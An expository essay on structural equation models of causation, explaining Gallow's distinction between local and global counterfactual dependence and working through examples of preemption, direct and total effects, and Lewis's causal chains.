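# Local and global counterfactual dependence in structural equation models of causation

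## What does a structural equation model say?

A structural equation model describes a situation using a set of variables, an equation for each variable whose value depends on others in the set, and assigned values for the rest. Econometricians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such models to work out what would follow from a change in one part of a system. Philosophers adopted them to answer the older question of when one particular event caused another. Many of their answers rest on counterfactual dependence, which holds when the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. A model can be used to check for this dependence in two ways. The first is to change the cause in the effect's own equation alone, keeping that equation's other inputs at their actual values. The second is to change the cause and carry the change through every equation. In *Causation,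 Production, and Dependence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2018) named the first relation local dependence and the second global dependence, and one can hold when the other does not.

Causal graphs and structural equations are older than philosophers' interest in them. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, traces the graphs to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and the equations to the economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo in the 1930s and 1940s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework its modern form in a 2000 book. Christopher Hitchcock, James Woodward, and Joseph Halpern (with Pearl) then built theories of causation on it.

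### Variables and equations

A variable stands for some matter that could have turned out in more than one way, and its values stand for the ways. For an event that either happens or doesn't, two values are enough: 1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't. Other variables need more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example. The knob has four settings, from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The gas level and the flame have the same four, and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three more variables take only the values 0 and 1: whether the gas is connected, whether someone presses the igniter, and whether the meat is on the grill. The equations are:

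- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

The variables on the left are *endogenous*, meaning that other variables in the model determine their values. Nothing in the model determines the other four, the *exogenous* variables, so the modeller assigns their values. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is on high, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on. Then the gas level is 1 × 3 = 3, the flame is 3 × 1 = 3, and the meat's value is 3, which means it is well done. The modeller assumes that factors not on the list, such as the oxygen in the air, stay at levels that make the equations hold.

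McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* lists three requirements on a model's variables that everyone in the field accepts, though people disagree about how to spell them out. The values of a variable must exclude one another, they must together cover every case, and different variables must concern distinct matters. The last requirement stops a model from treating logical relations as causal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it doesn't cause saying it loudly.

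The sign ":=" in the structural equation D := C means that C fixes the value of D, and not the other way round. The equation therefore cannot be reversed, whereas the ordinary equation D = C can be rewritten as C = D. People put up umbrellas when it rains, so a model in which the state of an umbrella fixes whether it rains has the causal structure backwards, as Gallow points out. This would be true even if umbrellas and rain matched perfectly.

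What an equation means at bottom is in dispute. Hitchcock reads it as a bundle of counterfactuals, statements of the form "if this had been so, that would have been so", with one for each combination of values on the right-hand side. The equation for the flame, with four gas levels and two states of the igniter, bundles eight of them. Pearl takes the equations themselves as basic and regards them as descriptions of the system's mechanisms. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, and McDonald observes that philosophers in the two camps argue about which events count as causes without settling this first. (Which equations are *correct* is another question, and some theories of causation turn on the answer.)

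A model without loops is easy to solve. Its variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only earlier variables, and working through the equations in that order gives every variable exactly one value. A model with a loop may not have a unique solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example Y := X + Z and X := Y − Z, with Z = 10. Both equations hold whenever Y is ten more than X, so they don't determine the value of either variable. Philosophers mostly set models with loops aside.

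### Two votes and a bill

Gallow tells a story called "Tax Cut" that is small enough to solve by hand. A proposal to lower corporate taxes needs one more vote. Tammy's constituents will be angry if she votes for it, but her campaign donors want it to pass, and she is prepared to face the anger if her vote is needed. Luckily for her, Sammy votes yes. The proposal passes by a single vote and Tammy is free to vote no. A slightly adapted version has four variables, each with the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

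- A: the donors will press Tammy if her vote is needed
- C: Sammy votes yes
- B: Tammy votes yes
- E: the bill passes

It has two equations:

- B := A and not C
- E := B or C

The logical words stand for arithmetic on 0 and 1. "X and Y" is the smaller of the two values, "X or Y" is the larger, and "not X" is 1 − X. So Tammy votes yes exactly when the donors will press her and Sammy has not voted yes, and the bill passes exactly when at least one of the two votes yes. A and C are exogenous, and their actual values are both 1.

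We solve the model by computing B first. Since C = 1, "not C" is 0. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so B = 0 and Tammy votes no. Then E is the larger of 0 and 1, so E = 1 and the bill passes.

The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears on the right-hand side of Y's equation. In this example, arrows run from A to B, from C to B, from B to E and from C to E. B and C are the *parents* of E, and A and C are the parents of B. A variable's *descendants* are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forwards, so B and E are descendants of both A and C. Two paths lead from Sammy's vote to the bill, one direct and one through Tammy.

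The graph holds less information than the equations. If the bill had needed both votes, the last equation would have been E := B and C, but the arrows would have been the same. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a parent of Y, which on McDonald's definition requires only that changing X would change Y under at least one setting of the other variables. Tammy's vote is a parent of the bill's passing because it would decide the outcome if Sammy voted no. Sammy in fact votes yes, so her vote makes no difference.

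### Interventions and counterfactuals

To work out what would have happened if Sammy had voted no, one performs an *intervention* on the model. This sets a variable to a chosen value, which replaces the variable's equation or, if the variable is exogenous, its assigned value. All the other equations stay the same. A counterfactual is true in a model if and only if its consequent is true in the solution of the altered model.

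When C is set to 0, "not C" is 1, A is still 1, and B is 1. E is the larger of 1 and 0, which is 1. If Sammy had voted no, Tammy would have voted yes and the bill would still have passed.

An intervention on Tammy's vote works differently, because her vote has an equation. Setting B to 1 replaces the equation "B := A and not C" with B = 1. C keeps its value of 1, so in the model, if Tammy had voted yes, Sammy would still have voted yes. In conversation, one might instead reason that Tammy votes yes only when her vote is needed, so if she had voted yes, Sammy must have voted no. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best-known attempt to define causation by counterfactuals, called this *backtracking* and excluded it from the analysis of causation, because otherwise an effect could count as a cause of its own causes. Structural equation models exclude backtracking by replacing the equation,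 which removes the arrows into the altered variable so that changes affect only its descendants.

Lewis pictured the change as a small miracle that occurs just before the event in question. Pearl calls it surgery. A randomised drug trial approximates it in practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does. According to the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, any causal process can make the change, even without human action, if it comes from outside the system in the right way.

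The procedure assumes *modularity*, which means that one could break a single equation and leave the others intact. Some disturbances break more than one. Striking Sammy's vote from the record before Tammy's turn, for example, would cut its influence on the bill as well as on Tammy, so it would not count as an intervention on Tammy's vote. Nancy Cartwright has criticised the assumption that real systems are modular, and Daniel Hausman and Woodward have defended it.

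Setting a variable to the value it already has can still change what follows from a model, because the intervention removes that variable's equation. Tammy actually votes no, but if an intervention sets B to 0 and another then sets C to 0, E is 0. In the model, it is therefore true that if Tammy had voted no, then if Sammy had voted no, the bill would have failed. It is also true that Tammy voted no. Yet "if Sammy had voted no, the bill would have failed" is false, as calculated earlier. The usual rule of inference from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q" therefore fails for these conditionals, because the first intervention fixes Tammy's vote, which otherwise responds to Sammy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the grill example and credits the underlying logic to R. Briggs (2012).

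### Neuron diagrams

Philosophers of causation often present their cases as drawings of imaginary neurons. Each circle represents a neuron that can fire or stay dormant at one particular time. The circle is grey if the neuron fires and white if it doesn't. An arrow is a stimulating connection. If the neuron at its tail fires, the neuron at its head fires too, unless something inhibits it. A line that ends in a small circle is an inhibiting connection. If the neuron at its start fires, the neuron at its end doesn't fire, even if other neurons stimulate it.

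Gallow also uses a neuron diagram that corresponds to the vote. The two neurons on the left, A and C, are grey. A stimulates B and C inhibits it, so B is white. B and C each have a stimulating connection to E, which is grey because C fired. The four neurons have the same equations as the four variables in the story.

A neuron diagram looks like a causal graph, but its colours show what actually happened. A causal graph has no colours, and its nodes are variables whose values have to come from the equations. Every connection between neurons either stimulates or inhibits, but Hitchcock notes that some dependence is of neither kind. For example, if a neuron fires if and only if exactly one of two others fires, each of those two sometimes makes it fire and sometimes prevents it from firing. C, B and E form a triangle, in which one is connected to another both directly and through the third. Hitchcock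 reported in 2001 that neither he nor anyone he had asked had ever seen three neurons connected this way.

Hitchcock later argued that neuron diagrams are a poor way to represent stories about people and rocks. Gallow avoids this problem by treating the neurons as the system being modelled and the equations as the model. A network is then a small imaginary system with known laws, and a theory of causation has to correctly identify what causes what in it.

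### Causes in the single case

Philosophers distinguish *actual* causation (also called token or singular causation), which relates particular events, as in "The drought caused the famine", from *general* causation, which relates kinds of events, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes". One can hold without the other. In an example from Michael Scriven, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation, a man reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. His reaching caused the stain, though reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause carpet stains.

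A model of a particular vote, even with all its values filled in, doesn't determine what actually caused what. The graph has an arrow from Tammy's vote to the passing of the bill because whether the bill passes depends in part on how she votes. But she voted no, and her vote did not cause the bill to pass. A theory of actual causation has to add a criterion for identifying the causes from the equations and the actual values.

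The simplest candidate is the "but for" test, under which a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. In a model, C = c caused E = e if and only if C and E actually have these values and intervening to set C to some other value would give E a value other than e. The test works well in the grill example. The flame was high and the meat was well done. Setting the flame to 1 would have made the meat rare, so the high flame was a cause.

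Sammy's vote fails the test, because C's only other value is 0 and setting C to 0 leaves E at 1. Yet the vote plainly seems to have got the bill through, and Gallow counts it as a cause. It fails the test because of the donors. If A had been 0, Tammy would have voted no whatever Sammy did. Setting C to 0 would then have given E = 0, and Sammy's vote would have passed the test. Sammy votes yes, Tammy votes no and the bill goes through in both versions, which differ only in what the donors were ready to do.

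## How is dependence tested in one equation and in the whole system?

Changing Sammy's vote to no also changes Tammy's, so the bill's passing doesn't depend on him under the but-for test. That test uses every equation in the model, including the one that makes Tammy a substitute. Gallow adds a second test that uses only the equation for the bill.

### The local model

For any variable E that has an equation, Gallow defines the *local model at E*, which consists of E, its parents and its equation. The parents are exogenous in the local model, even if they have equations in the full model, and they keep their actual values from the full model. For the bill, the local model is E := B or C, with B = 0 and C = 1. This model leaves out Tammy's equation and the variable for the donors, which is not a parent of E because the donors affect the bill only through Tammy.

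Let c and e be the actual values of C and E. Gallow's two relations are then:

- E = e *locally depends* on C = c if and only if setting C to some other value in the local model at E gives E a value other than e.
- E = e *globally depends* on C = c if and only if setting C to some other value in the whole model gives E a value other than e.

Global dependence is what the but-for test looks for. To check for local dependence:

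1. Solve the whole model to find the actual values of E and its parents.
2. Write down E's equation and discard all the others.
3. If C is not on the right-hand side, stop. E does not locally depend on C.
4. Otherwise, put in another value for C, leave the other parents at their actual values, and calculate E.
5. Do the same for C's remaining values. E locally depends on C if any of them changes E.

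To check for global dependence:

1. Solve the whole model to find the actual value of E.
2. Intervene on C to set it to another value.
3. Solve the altered model.
4. Do the same for C's remaining values. E globally depends on C if any of them changes E.

In the voting example, the actual values are A = 1, C = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. For the local test, we set C = 0 in the equation E := B or C and keep B at its actual value of 0. E is then 0, so the bill's passing locally depends on Sammy's yes. The global test repeats the but-for calculation. When C = 0, Tammy votes yes and E is still 1, so the bill's passing does not globally depend on Sammy's yes.

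Both calculations set Sammy's vote to no in the equation for the bill. The local one uses Tammy's actual vote, which was no, while the global one uses the yes she would have cast. We could also get the local result from the whole model by intervening to set both votes to no. In general, E locally depends on C when changing C would change E while further interventions hold E's other parents at their actual values. These interventions may produce a combination of values that would never occur without them, as here, where the donors are ready to press Tammy and so the two legislators would never both vote no.

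The tests also require different knowledge. Someone who saw how both legislators voted and knows the rule for passing bills can run the local test without having heard of the donors. The global test requires knowing what Tammy would have done.

The phrase "some other value" matters when C has more than two values. Suppose Sammy can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and Tammy steps in if he votes no but not if he abstains. Sammy votes yes. The bill would still have passed if he had voted no, but it would have failed if he had abstained. Gallow's 2018 definition requires only one alternative that changes the outcome, so the bill's passing globally depends on Sammy's yes. Naming the contrast is more informative. The bill's passing rather than failing globally depends on Sammy's voting yes rather than abstaining, but not on his voting yes rather than no. Andreas and Günther report in *The Epochetic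 Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that the published theory, Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021), states local dependence in this "rather than" form. They add that the extra clauses make no difference when every variable has two values and a contrast must differ from the actual value.

### Neither test implies the other

The table below shows five small models. In all of them, C and E have the actual value 1, and each test changes C to 0.

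| Equations | Other actual values | C = 0 in the local model | C = 0 in the whole model | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E := C | none | E = 0 | E = 0 | Local and global |
| E := B or C; B := A and not C | A = 1, B = 0 | B stays 0, so E = 0 | B becomes 1, so E = 1 | Local only |
| E := B or C; B := C | B = 1 | B stays 1, so E = 1 | B becomes 0, so E = 0 | Global only |
| E := D; D := C | D = 1 | C is not in the local model | D becomes 0, so E = 0 | Global only |
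| E := A or C | A = 1 | A stays 1, so E = 1 | A stays 1, so E = 1 | Neither |

Under the equation B := C, Tammy votes however Sammy votes. Both vote yes, and the bill has one more vote than it needs. With her vote held at yes, the bill would have passed even if he had voted no, so there is no local dependence. His vote is still a parent of the bill's passing, because it would determine whether the bill passed if Tammy's vote were fixed at no. There is global dependence, because if he had voted no, she would have too, and the bill would have failed.

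In the model with D, the local test fails because C reaches E only through D, so E's equation has no C term to vary. A telephone example that Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober used in 1983, retold in Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, has the same structure. You call me, the phone rings, and I pick it up. I have no caller ID, so I respond only to the ringing. Holding the ringing fixed would make your call irrelevant to my picking up, which is plainly wrong. Eells and Sober used the example to argue against holding intermediate events fixed. Gallow accepts that local dependence alone cannot cover such cases and handles them with a separate condition on chains.

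In the model with E := A or C, A stands for the vote of another legislator, who has made up her mind to vote yes. Nothing Sammy does affects her vote, so holding it fixed gives the same result as letting it respond. One yes vote is enough to pass the bill, so its passing doesn't depend on Sammy's vote by either test.

### When the tests have to agree

For a parent C of E, the tests can disagree only if C also influences another of E's parents. More exactly, if no other parent of E is a descendant of C, then every alternative value of C gives the same value of E in the local model and in the whole model. The proof has three steps:

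1. Setting C to a new value c* in the whole model changes only C and its descendants. Consider any other variable. If it is exogenous, it keeps its assigned value. If it has an equation, none of its parents is C or a descendant of C, since otherwise it would be a descendant of C itself. Solving the equations in order, we therefore reach it with all its parents at their actual values, and it takes its own actual value.
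2. By assumption, E's other parents are among these unaffected variables. They have their actual values in the altered whole model, and the local model assigns them the same values by definition.
3. E's equation is the same in both models. It receives c* for C and the actual values for the rest, so it gives the same result.

The graph therefore shows that the two tests agree about a parent C of E if the arrow from C to E is the only path between them. A second path through another parent makes disagreement possible, but whether the tests disagree depends on the equations and the actual values. For example, if the donors have no interest in the bill, Tammy's vote is still a descendant of Sammy's in the graph, but it doesn't respond to his, and the bill's passing depends on Sammy's vote under both tests.

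A medical example from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows the influence of the actual values more clearly. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, and the treatment works only when aspirin is present. Let C be the treatment, B the aspirin and E recovery, with B := C and E := B and C. If the patient is treated, all three variables are 1. Without the treatment, he does not recover whether or not he still takes the aspirin, so recovery depends on the treatment under both tests.

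Now suppose he is untreated and all three variables are 0. In the local model, we give him the treatment but leave the aspirin at 0, and he doesn't recover. In the whole model, he gets the treatment, takes the aspirin that goes with it and recovers. The equations and the graph are the same as before, but his failure to recover depends only globally on the lack of treatment.

### A linear example

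When variables stand for amounts, we can ask how much E changes as well as whether it changes. Consider these equations:

- B := 2C
- E := 2C − B

When C is 1, B is 2 and E is 0. If we raise C to 2, B stays at 2 in the local model, and E becomes 4 − 2 = 2. In the whole model, B rises to 4, and E is 4 − 4 = 0. Each additional unit of C adds 2 to E locally and nothing globally. E is 0 in the whole model for every value of C, because substituting 2C for B in E's equation gives E = 2C − 2C = 0.

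In general, with B := aC and E := dC + bB, increasing C by one unit changes E by d in the local model and by d + ab in the whole model. The term ab is the effect through B, because a one-unit increase in C changes B by a, and each unit increase in B changes E by b. Here d is 2, a is 2 and b is −1, so the total effect is 2 + (2 × −1) = 0. Weinberger gives the same decomposition for a linear model with terms for unlisted influences.

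Linear models can give a misleading picture of the local test. In a linear equation, a one-unit increase in C changes E by d whatever the value of B, so E always depends locally on each of its parents. The case of the follower, in which C is a parent of E but E depends on it only globally, can't occur in a linear model. It needs an equation in which one parent's value determines whether another matters, as with "or" and "and". Pearl makes the corresponding point about measurement, that the coefficient fully specifies a direct effect in linear systems, but in other systems the effect can vary with the values at which one holds the remaining variables.

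### Direct and total effects

Statisticians and epidemiologists drew a similar contrast before Gallow, under different names. They usually want to know how large an effect is across a population, whereas Gallow's tests concern one occasion on which the relevant values are settled.

The *total effect* of changing C from c to c* is the value of E after an intervention setting C to c*, minus its value after an intervention setting C to c. Neither intervention sets the variables between C and E. The *controlled direct effect* is the same difference when the interventions also fix all of E's other parents at chosen values, so there is one such effect for each choice of values. In the voting example, changing Sammy's vote from yes to no has a controlled direct effect of 0 − 1 = −1 if Tammy's vote is fixed at no, and 1 − 1 = 0 if hers is fixed at yes.

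In these terms, E globally depends on C when changing C from its actual value to some other value has a non-zero total effect on E on that occasion. E locally depends on C when the change has a non-zero controlled direct effect with E's other parents fixed *at their actual values*. Under Pearl's more permissive definition, C has a controlled direct effect if changing C changes E for some setting of the other variables, actual or not.

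A *natural direct effect* is closer to Gallow's idea. It is the effect of changing C while holding the intermediate variables at the values they would have had if C had kept its starting value. When C starts from its actual value, these are the actual values, so local dependence on a particular occasion is a natural direct effect of changing C from its actual value. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the definition to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl adopted and renamed it.

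Weinberger points out that the direct effect of changing a variable from 0 to 1 is not simply the reverse of changing it from 1 to 0, because the intermediate variables stay at different values in the two cases. Suppose that Sammy had voted no and Tammy had stepped in with a yes. The local model would then have B = 1 and C = 0, and changing C to 1 would leave E at 1. The bill's passing would therefore not locally depend on Sammy's vote, although it does when he votes yes. With total effects, however, reversing the direction of the change only reverses the sign.

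In law, the choice between the two kinds of effect can decide what a plaintiff has to show. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling by an American appeals court, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". If an applicant's sex affected her education and her education affected the hiring decision, the total effect of her sex would include that route. The court's question excludes it, because it holds her qualifications fixed and changes only the sex the employer sees on the application.

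Woodward's distinction between direct and total causes is also related, but it concerns variables and doesn't settle what caused what on a particular occasion. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* applies it to a system in which D is a direct cause of E, while C is a total cause of E but not a direct one. Weinberger explains that a direct cause is a variable with an arrow to the effect. C is therefore a direct cause of E whenever E locally depends on C, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, Tammy's vote is a direct cause of the bill's passing in Woodward's sense, but the bill's passing doesn't locally depend on her voting no, because Sammy's yes is enough.

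A variable is a total cause if intervening on it alone can change the effect or the effect's probability. This too can hold without global dependence on a particular occasion. Suppose the donors are ready to press Tammy on nine bills out of ten, and Sammy's vote has no influence on whether they are. If he always votes yes, every bill passes, and if he always votes no, 90 per cent pass. His vote is a total cause, with an average effect of ten percentage points. But when the donors are ready, a bill's passing doesn't globally depend on his yes vote.

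### The contraceptive pill and thrombosis

Germund Hesslow described the best-known case of opposing effects in 1976. Contraceptive pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk, but the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill therefore increases the risk of thrombosis along one path and reduces it along the other.

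Some invented figures show how the two could cancel. Suppose that the chemical adds 2 cases of thrombosis per 1,000 women, that pregnancy adds 5 per 1,000 among women who become pregnant, and that the pill lowers the chance of pregnancy by 40 percentage points. The prevented pregnancies would have added 0.4 × 5 = 2 cases per 1,000. The total effect of the pill is 2 − 2 = 0, although its direct effect is 2. (The effect counts as direct here because the model has a variable for pregnancy but none for the chemical.)

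Among women who could not become pregnant, the pill prevents no pregnancies, so its total effect is the same as its direct effect, 2 cases per 1,000. Pearl gives this as a reason to care about the direct effect, which represents a stable biological relationship that carries over from one population to another, while the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that influences pregnancy. A woman deciding whether to take the pill may still care more about the total effect, since she will live with both the direct effect and any effect through pregnancy.

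Hesslow's case divided philosophers who defined causes as things that raise the probability of their effects. Eells held that one should never hold fixed an intermediate variable such as pregnancy. He accepted that the pill influences pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that both influence thrombosis. But he denied that the pill is relevant to thrombosis in two ways in any single population. Nancy Cartwright replied that one should hold pregnancy fixed for women in whom the pill was not what prevented it. On her view, one can't find the pill's general influence without first knowing what it caused in particular women.

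Weinberger argues that both of them were wrong to treat the two paths as a matter of how to sort women into groups. With structural equations, we can ask what would have happened to a single woman if she had taken the pill and her pregnancy status had been what it would have been without it. This gives the "two ways" a definite meaning in a population of identical women. But the answer relies heavily on the equations, since no one can observe the same woman both taking the pill and not taking it.

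In *Of humean bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) discusses the pill and a case of two assassins as part of his argument that philosophers should try to describe the many ways in which events are connected rather than look for a single causal relation. On that view, "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" can have one answer about the direct effect and another about the total effect, and neither has to be the real answer.

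The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preemption in similar terms, as two paths from a cause to an effect that cancel each other out. The comparison is helpful but inexact. In the linear example, the direct path contributes 2 and the path through B contributes −2, which add up to the total effect of 0. The contributions in the voting example don't add up this way. Changing Sammy's vote to no while Tammy's stays at no changes E by −1. Changing Tammy's vote to the yes she would have cast, while Sammy's stays at yes, changes E by 0. The sum is −1, but the total effect is 0. Tammy's yes matters only when Sammy's is missing, so one cannot measure its contribution while his vote stays at yes.

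### What total effects leave out

A trial that randomly assigned the pill and found no difference in thrombosis would have measured the total effect correctly. But the result would be the same whether the pill had no influence or two influences that cancelled. The average effect could also be zero if the pill harmed some women and protected as many others, which differs from two opposing paths in the same woman.

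To measure a controlled direct effect, an experimenter can assign both the treatment and the intermediate variable at random. Natural direct effects are harder to measure. In Pearl's aspirin example, the experimenter would have to give each patient the treatment along with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the treatment. This requires observing the same patients with and without the treatment, as Robins and Greenland had pointed out, and that is seldom possible. When it isn't, researchers have to rely on further assumptions about how the variables are related.

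Several total effects together can reveal more than one alone. In the linear example, intervening on C alone shows that each unit of C adds 2 to B and 0 to E. Intervening on B alone shows that each unit of B subtracts 1 from E. Since the path through B contributes 2 × −1 = −2 and the total effect of C on E is 0, the direct contribution of C must be 2. A researcher who knew that the equations were linear, and which variables came first, could therefore work out E's equation from total effects.

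The voting example shows why this doesn't work in general. Suppose that the donors are ready to press Tammy, and compare the rule E := B or C with one under which the bill passes however Sammy and Tammy vote. If we set Sammy's vote to no, Tammy votes yes and the bill passes under either rule. If we instead set Tammy's vote to yes or no, or make the donors lose interest, the bill still passes under either rule because Sammy votes yes. Every total effect on the bill is therefore zero under both rules.

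The rules give different results only when both legislators vote no, and intervening on a single variable can't make that happen. To tell the rules apart, we have to fix Tammy's vote at no and then change Sammy's, or call off the donors and change Sammy's vote as well.

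## What does the one-equation test add when the effect had a backup?

Sammy's vote fails the but-for test because Tammy would have voted yes if Sammy hadn't. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where a cause brings about an effect and also cuts off a backup that would otherwise have brought it about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation, Patricia has a terminal disease, and a clerical error leads her doctors to give her a fatal dose of morphine. The morphine killed her, but the disease would have killed her without it.

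When an effect had a backup, the but-for test misses the cause and can't distinguish it from the backup. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual theories, two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim, the first pulls her trigger, and the second sees this and doesn't shoot. Either assassin alone would have killed the dictator, so he would still have died if one of them had been absent. The but-for test therefore gives the same result for both assassins, although only the first killed him.

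Nearly everyone who writes on such cases agrees that the preempting event is a cause. The entry on the metaphysics of causation lists Beckers and Vennekens as dissenters, and the entry on counterfactual theories adds Northcott, who argued in 2021 that preemption does not undermine the view that causation is dependence. Most philosophers have instead kept dependence as one part of causation and looked for something to add to it.

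### Lewis's chains

In Lewis's 1973 theory, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An event c causes an event e if and only if a chain of actual events leads from c to e, and each event in the chain depends on the one before it. Dependence is sufficient because a chain can have a single step. Lewis stated this in terms of events and possible worlds rather than equations. In a model, each of his steps is a case of global dependence, because he lets a change in the earlier event affect everything that responds to it, directly or indirectly.

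The assassins fit a model with five variables. C is 1 if the first assassin fires, D if her bullet is in flight, A if the second assassin takes aim, B if he fires, and E if the dictator dies:

- D := C
- B := A and not C
- E := B or D

With A = C = 1, we get D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. Setting C to 0 makes D = 0 and B = 1, so E is still 1 and the death does not depend on the first assassin's shot. But the route through the bullet has two steps, and both hold:

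1. *From the shot to the bullet.* Setting C to 0 makes D = 0.
2. *From the bullet to the death.* Setting D to 0 leaves C at 1. The second assassin has still seen her fire, so B stays at 0, and E = 0.

The shot is therefore a cause of the death. The second assassin wasn't going to fire anyway, so setting A to 0 changes no other variable, and no chain begins with his taking aim.

The second step relies on the ban on backtracking. If we reasoned from the missing bullet that the first assassin never fired, we would conclude that the second assassin fired and the dictator died. Andreas and Günther point out that Lewis's solution fails if such reasoning is allowed.

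It also relies on timing. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has dropped out, so the death depends on the bullet alone. Lewis called cases like this *early preemption* because the backup's route to the effect is cut off before the cause's own route is complete.

### A cause with nothing in between

Sammy's vote is a parent of the bill's passing, and the only variable between them is Tammy's vote, so there are two routes to check. The direct step from C to E is just the but-for test, which fails. On the route through Tammy, setting C to 0 makes B = 1, so her no depends on his yes. But setting B to 1 leaves E at 1, because Sammy's yes is enough, so the bill's passing doesn't depend on her no. On Lewis's theory, Sammy's vote therefore did not cause the bill to pass.

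The local test needs no intermediate step: with Tammy's vote held at no, the bill fails without Sammy's yes.

A defender of Lewis could reply that the model leaves out an intermediate event. Suppose a clerk records Sammy's vote, and let D stand for the record. If the bill passes on the basis of the record, the equations are the same as for the assassins. The model then contains the missing chain, because without the record, Tammy would still have heard Sammy say yes and voted no, and the bill would have failed. An actual legislature nearly always has some event like this. But whether Sammy's vote was a cause shouldn't depend on whether the model includes the clerk's record, and some systems have no such event. In Gallow's neuron version of the vote, the neurons are the whole system and none lies between C and E, yet C's firing still seems to have made E fire.

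The reply also assumes that Tammy responds to Sammy himself. If she instead waits to see the clerk's record, her equation is B := A and not D. Without the record she would have voted yes and the bill would have passed, so the extra variable doesn't give Lewis a chain.

### A backup that never steps down

Ned Hall's story of two rock-throwers has the same equations as the version in which Tammy watches the clerk. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Let C and A be Suzy's and Billy's throws, D and B the hits by their respective rocks, and E the shattering:

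- D := C
- B := A and not D
- E := B or D

Suzy and Billy both throw, so A = C = 1. Suzy's rock hits (D = 1), Billy's doesn't (B = 0), and the bottle shatters (E = 1). Suzy's hit globally depends on her throw, since setting C to 0 makes D = 0. But the shattering doesn't globally depend on her hit, so the chain of global dependence from her throw to the shattering is incomplete. If we set D to 0, the bottle is still standing when Billy's rock arrives, so B = 1 and E = 1.

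Lewis called this *late preemption*, in which the backup can still bring about the effect until the effect has happened. Patricia's case is another example, because the disease remained deadly until she died. Adding detail doesn't restore the chain of dependence, because removing any stage of the rock's flight leaves Billy's rock on course.

Under the local test, E does depend on D. If we hold B at 0 in E := B or D and change D from 1 to 0, E changes from 1 to 0. D also depends locally on C, because C is the only variable on the right-hand side of D's equation. A chain of *local* dependence therefore runs from Suzy's throw to the shattering. No such chain runs from Billy's throw, because D is 1 in the equation for his hit, so B is 0 whether or not he throws.

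From Suzy's hit onwards, the bottle example has the same equations as the vote example, with her hit in place of Sammy's yes. In both examples, the backup responds to the same variable that acts directly on the effect, so the backup is no longer blocked whenever Lewis's test removes that variable.

Lewis knew that his chains couldn't handle late preemption. One possible repair is to treat the shattering as a *fragile* event, one that could not have happened at a different time or in a different way. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle slightly later, so without Suzy's throw this very shattering would not have occurred. Lewis rejected the idea because it would count too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner would be a cause of the victim's death.

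In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed another repair, *quasi-dependence*. If Suzy had thrown in exactly the same way with Billy absent, the shattering would have depended on her throw. The process from her arm to the broken glass has the same intrinsic character in both situations, so Lewis proposed that the actual shattering "quasi-depends" on the throw. Like the local test, this prevents Billy's rock from serving as a backup. But Lewis compares the actual process with a copy of it in other surroundings, so he needs a standard for when two processes match. The local test stays with the actual situation and needs only the equation for the shattering and the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

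### The preliminary proposal

Gallow (2018), in *Causation as Production and Dependence*, a handout for a talk, put forward a first proposal: either local or global dependence is enough for causation. The global half covers Tammy the follower, who votes however Sammy votes, and the local half covers Tammy the substitute. (At the same stage of the argument, Gallow's longer paper from that October states only the local half, and it takes up global dependence later.)

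The proposal alone doesn't make the first assassin's shot a cause of the death. The shot is not in the equation for the death, so the death doesn't depend on it locally, and because of the backup it doesn't depend on it globally either. In the bottle example, the proposal makes Suzy's hit a cause of the shattering, but not her throw. To count the shot and the throw as causes, we again need chains of dependence. The table shows what each condition implies when C is the preempting cause and E is the effect.

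| Case | E globally depends on C | E locally depends on C | Chain of global steps | Chain of local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassins (early preemption) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vote (direct connection) | No | Yes | No | Yes, in one step |
| Bottle (late preemption) | No | No | No | Yes |

In every row, a chain of local steps leads from the cause to the effect, and no such chain leads from the backup in any of the three cases. Gallow keeps chains, "roughly as" Lewis had them, but simply replacing Lewis's global steps with local ones is not enough, because not every chain of dependence is a case of causation. Suppose Chris smokes, gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. Each event depends on the one before, but it is hard to believe that smoking caused him to survive.

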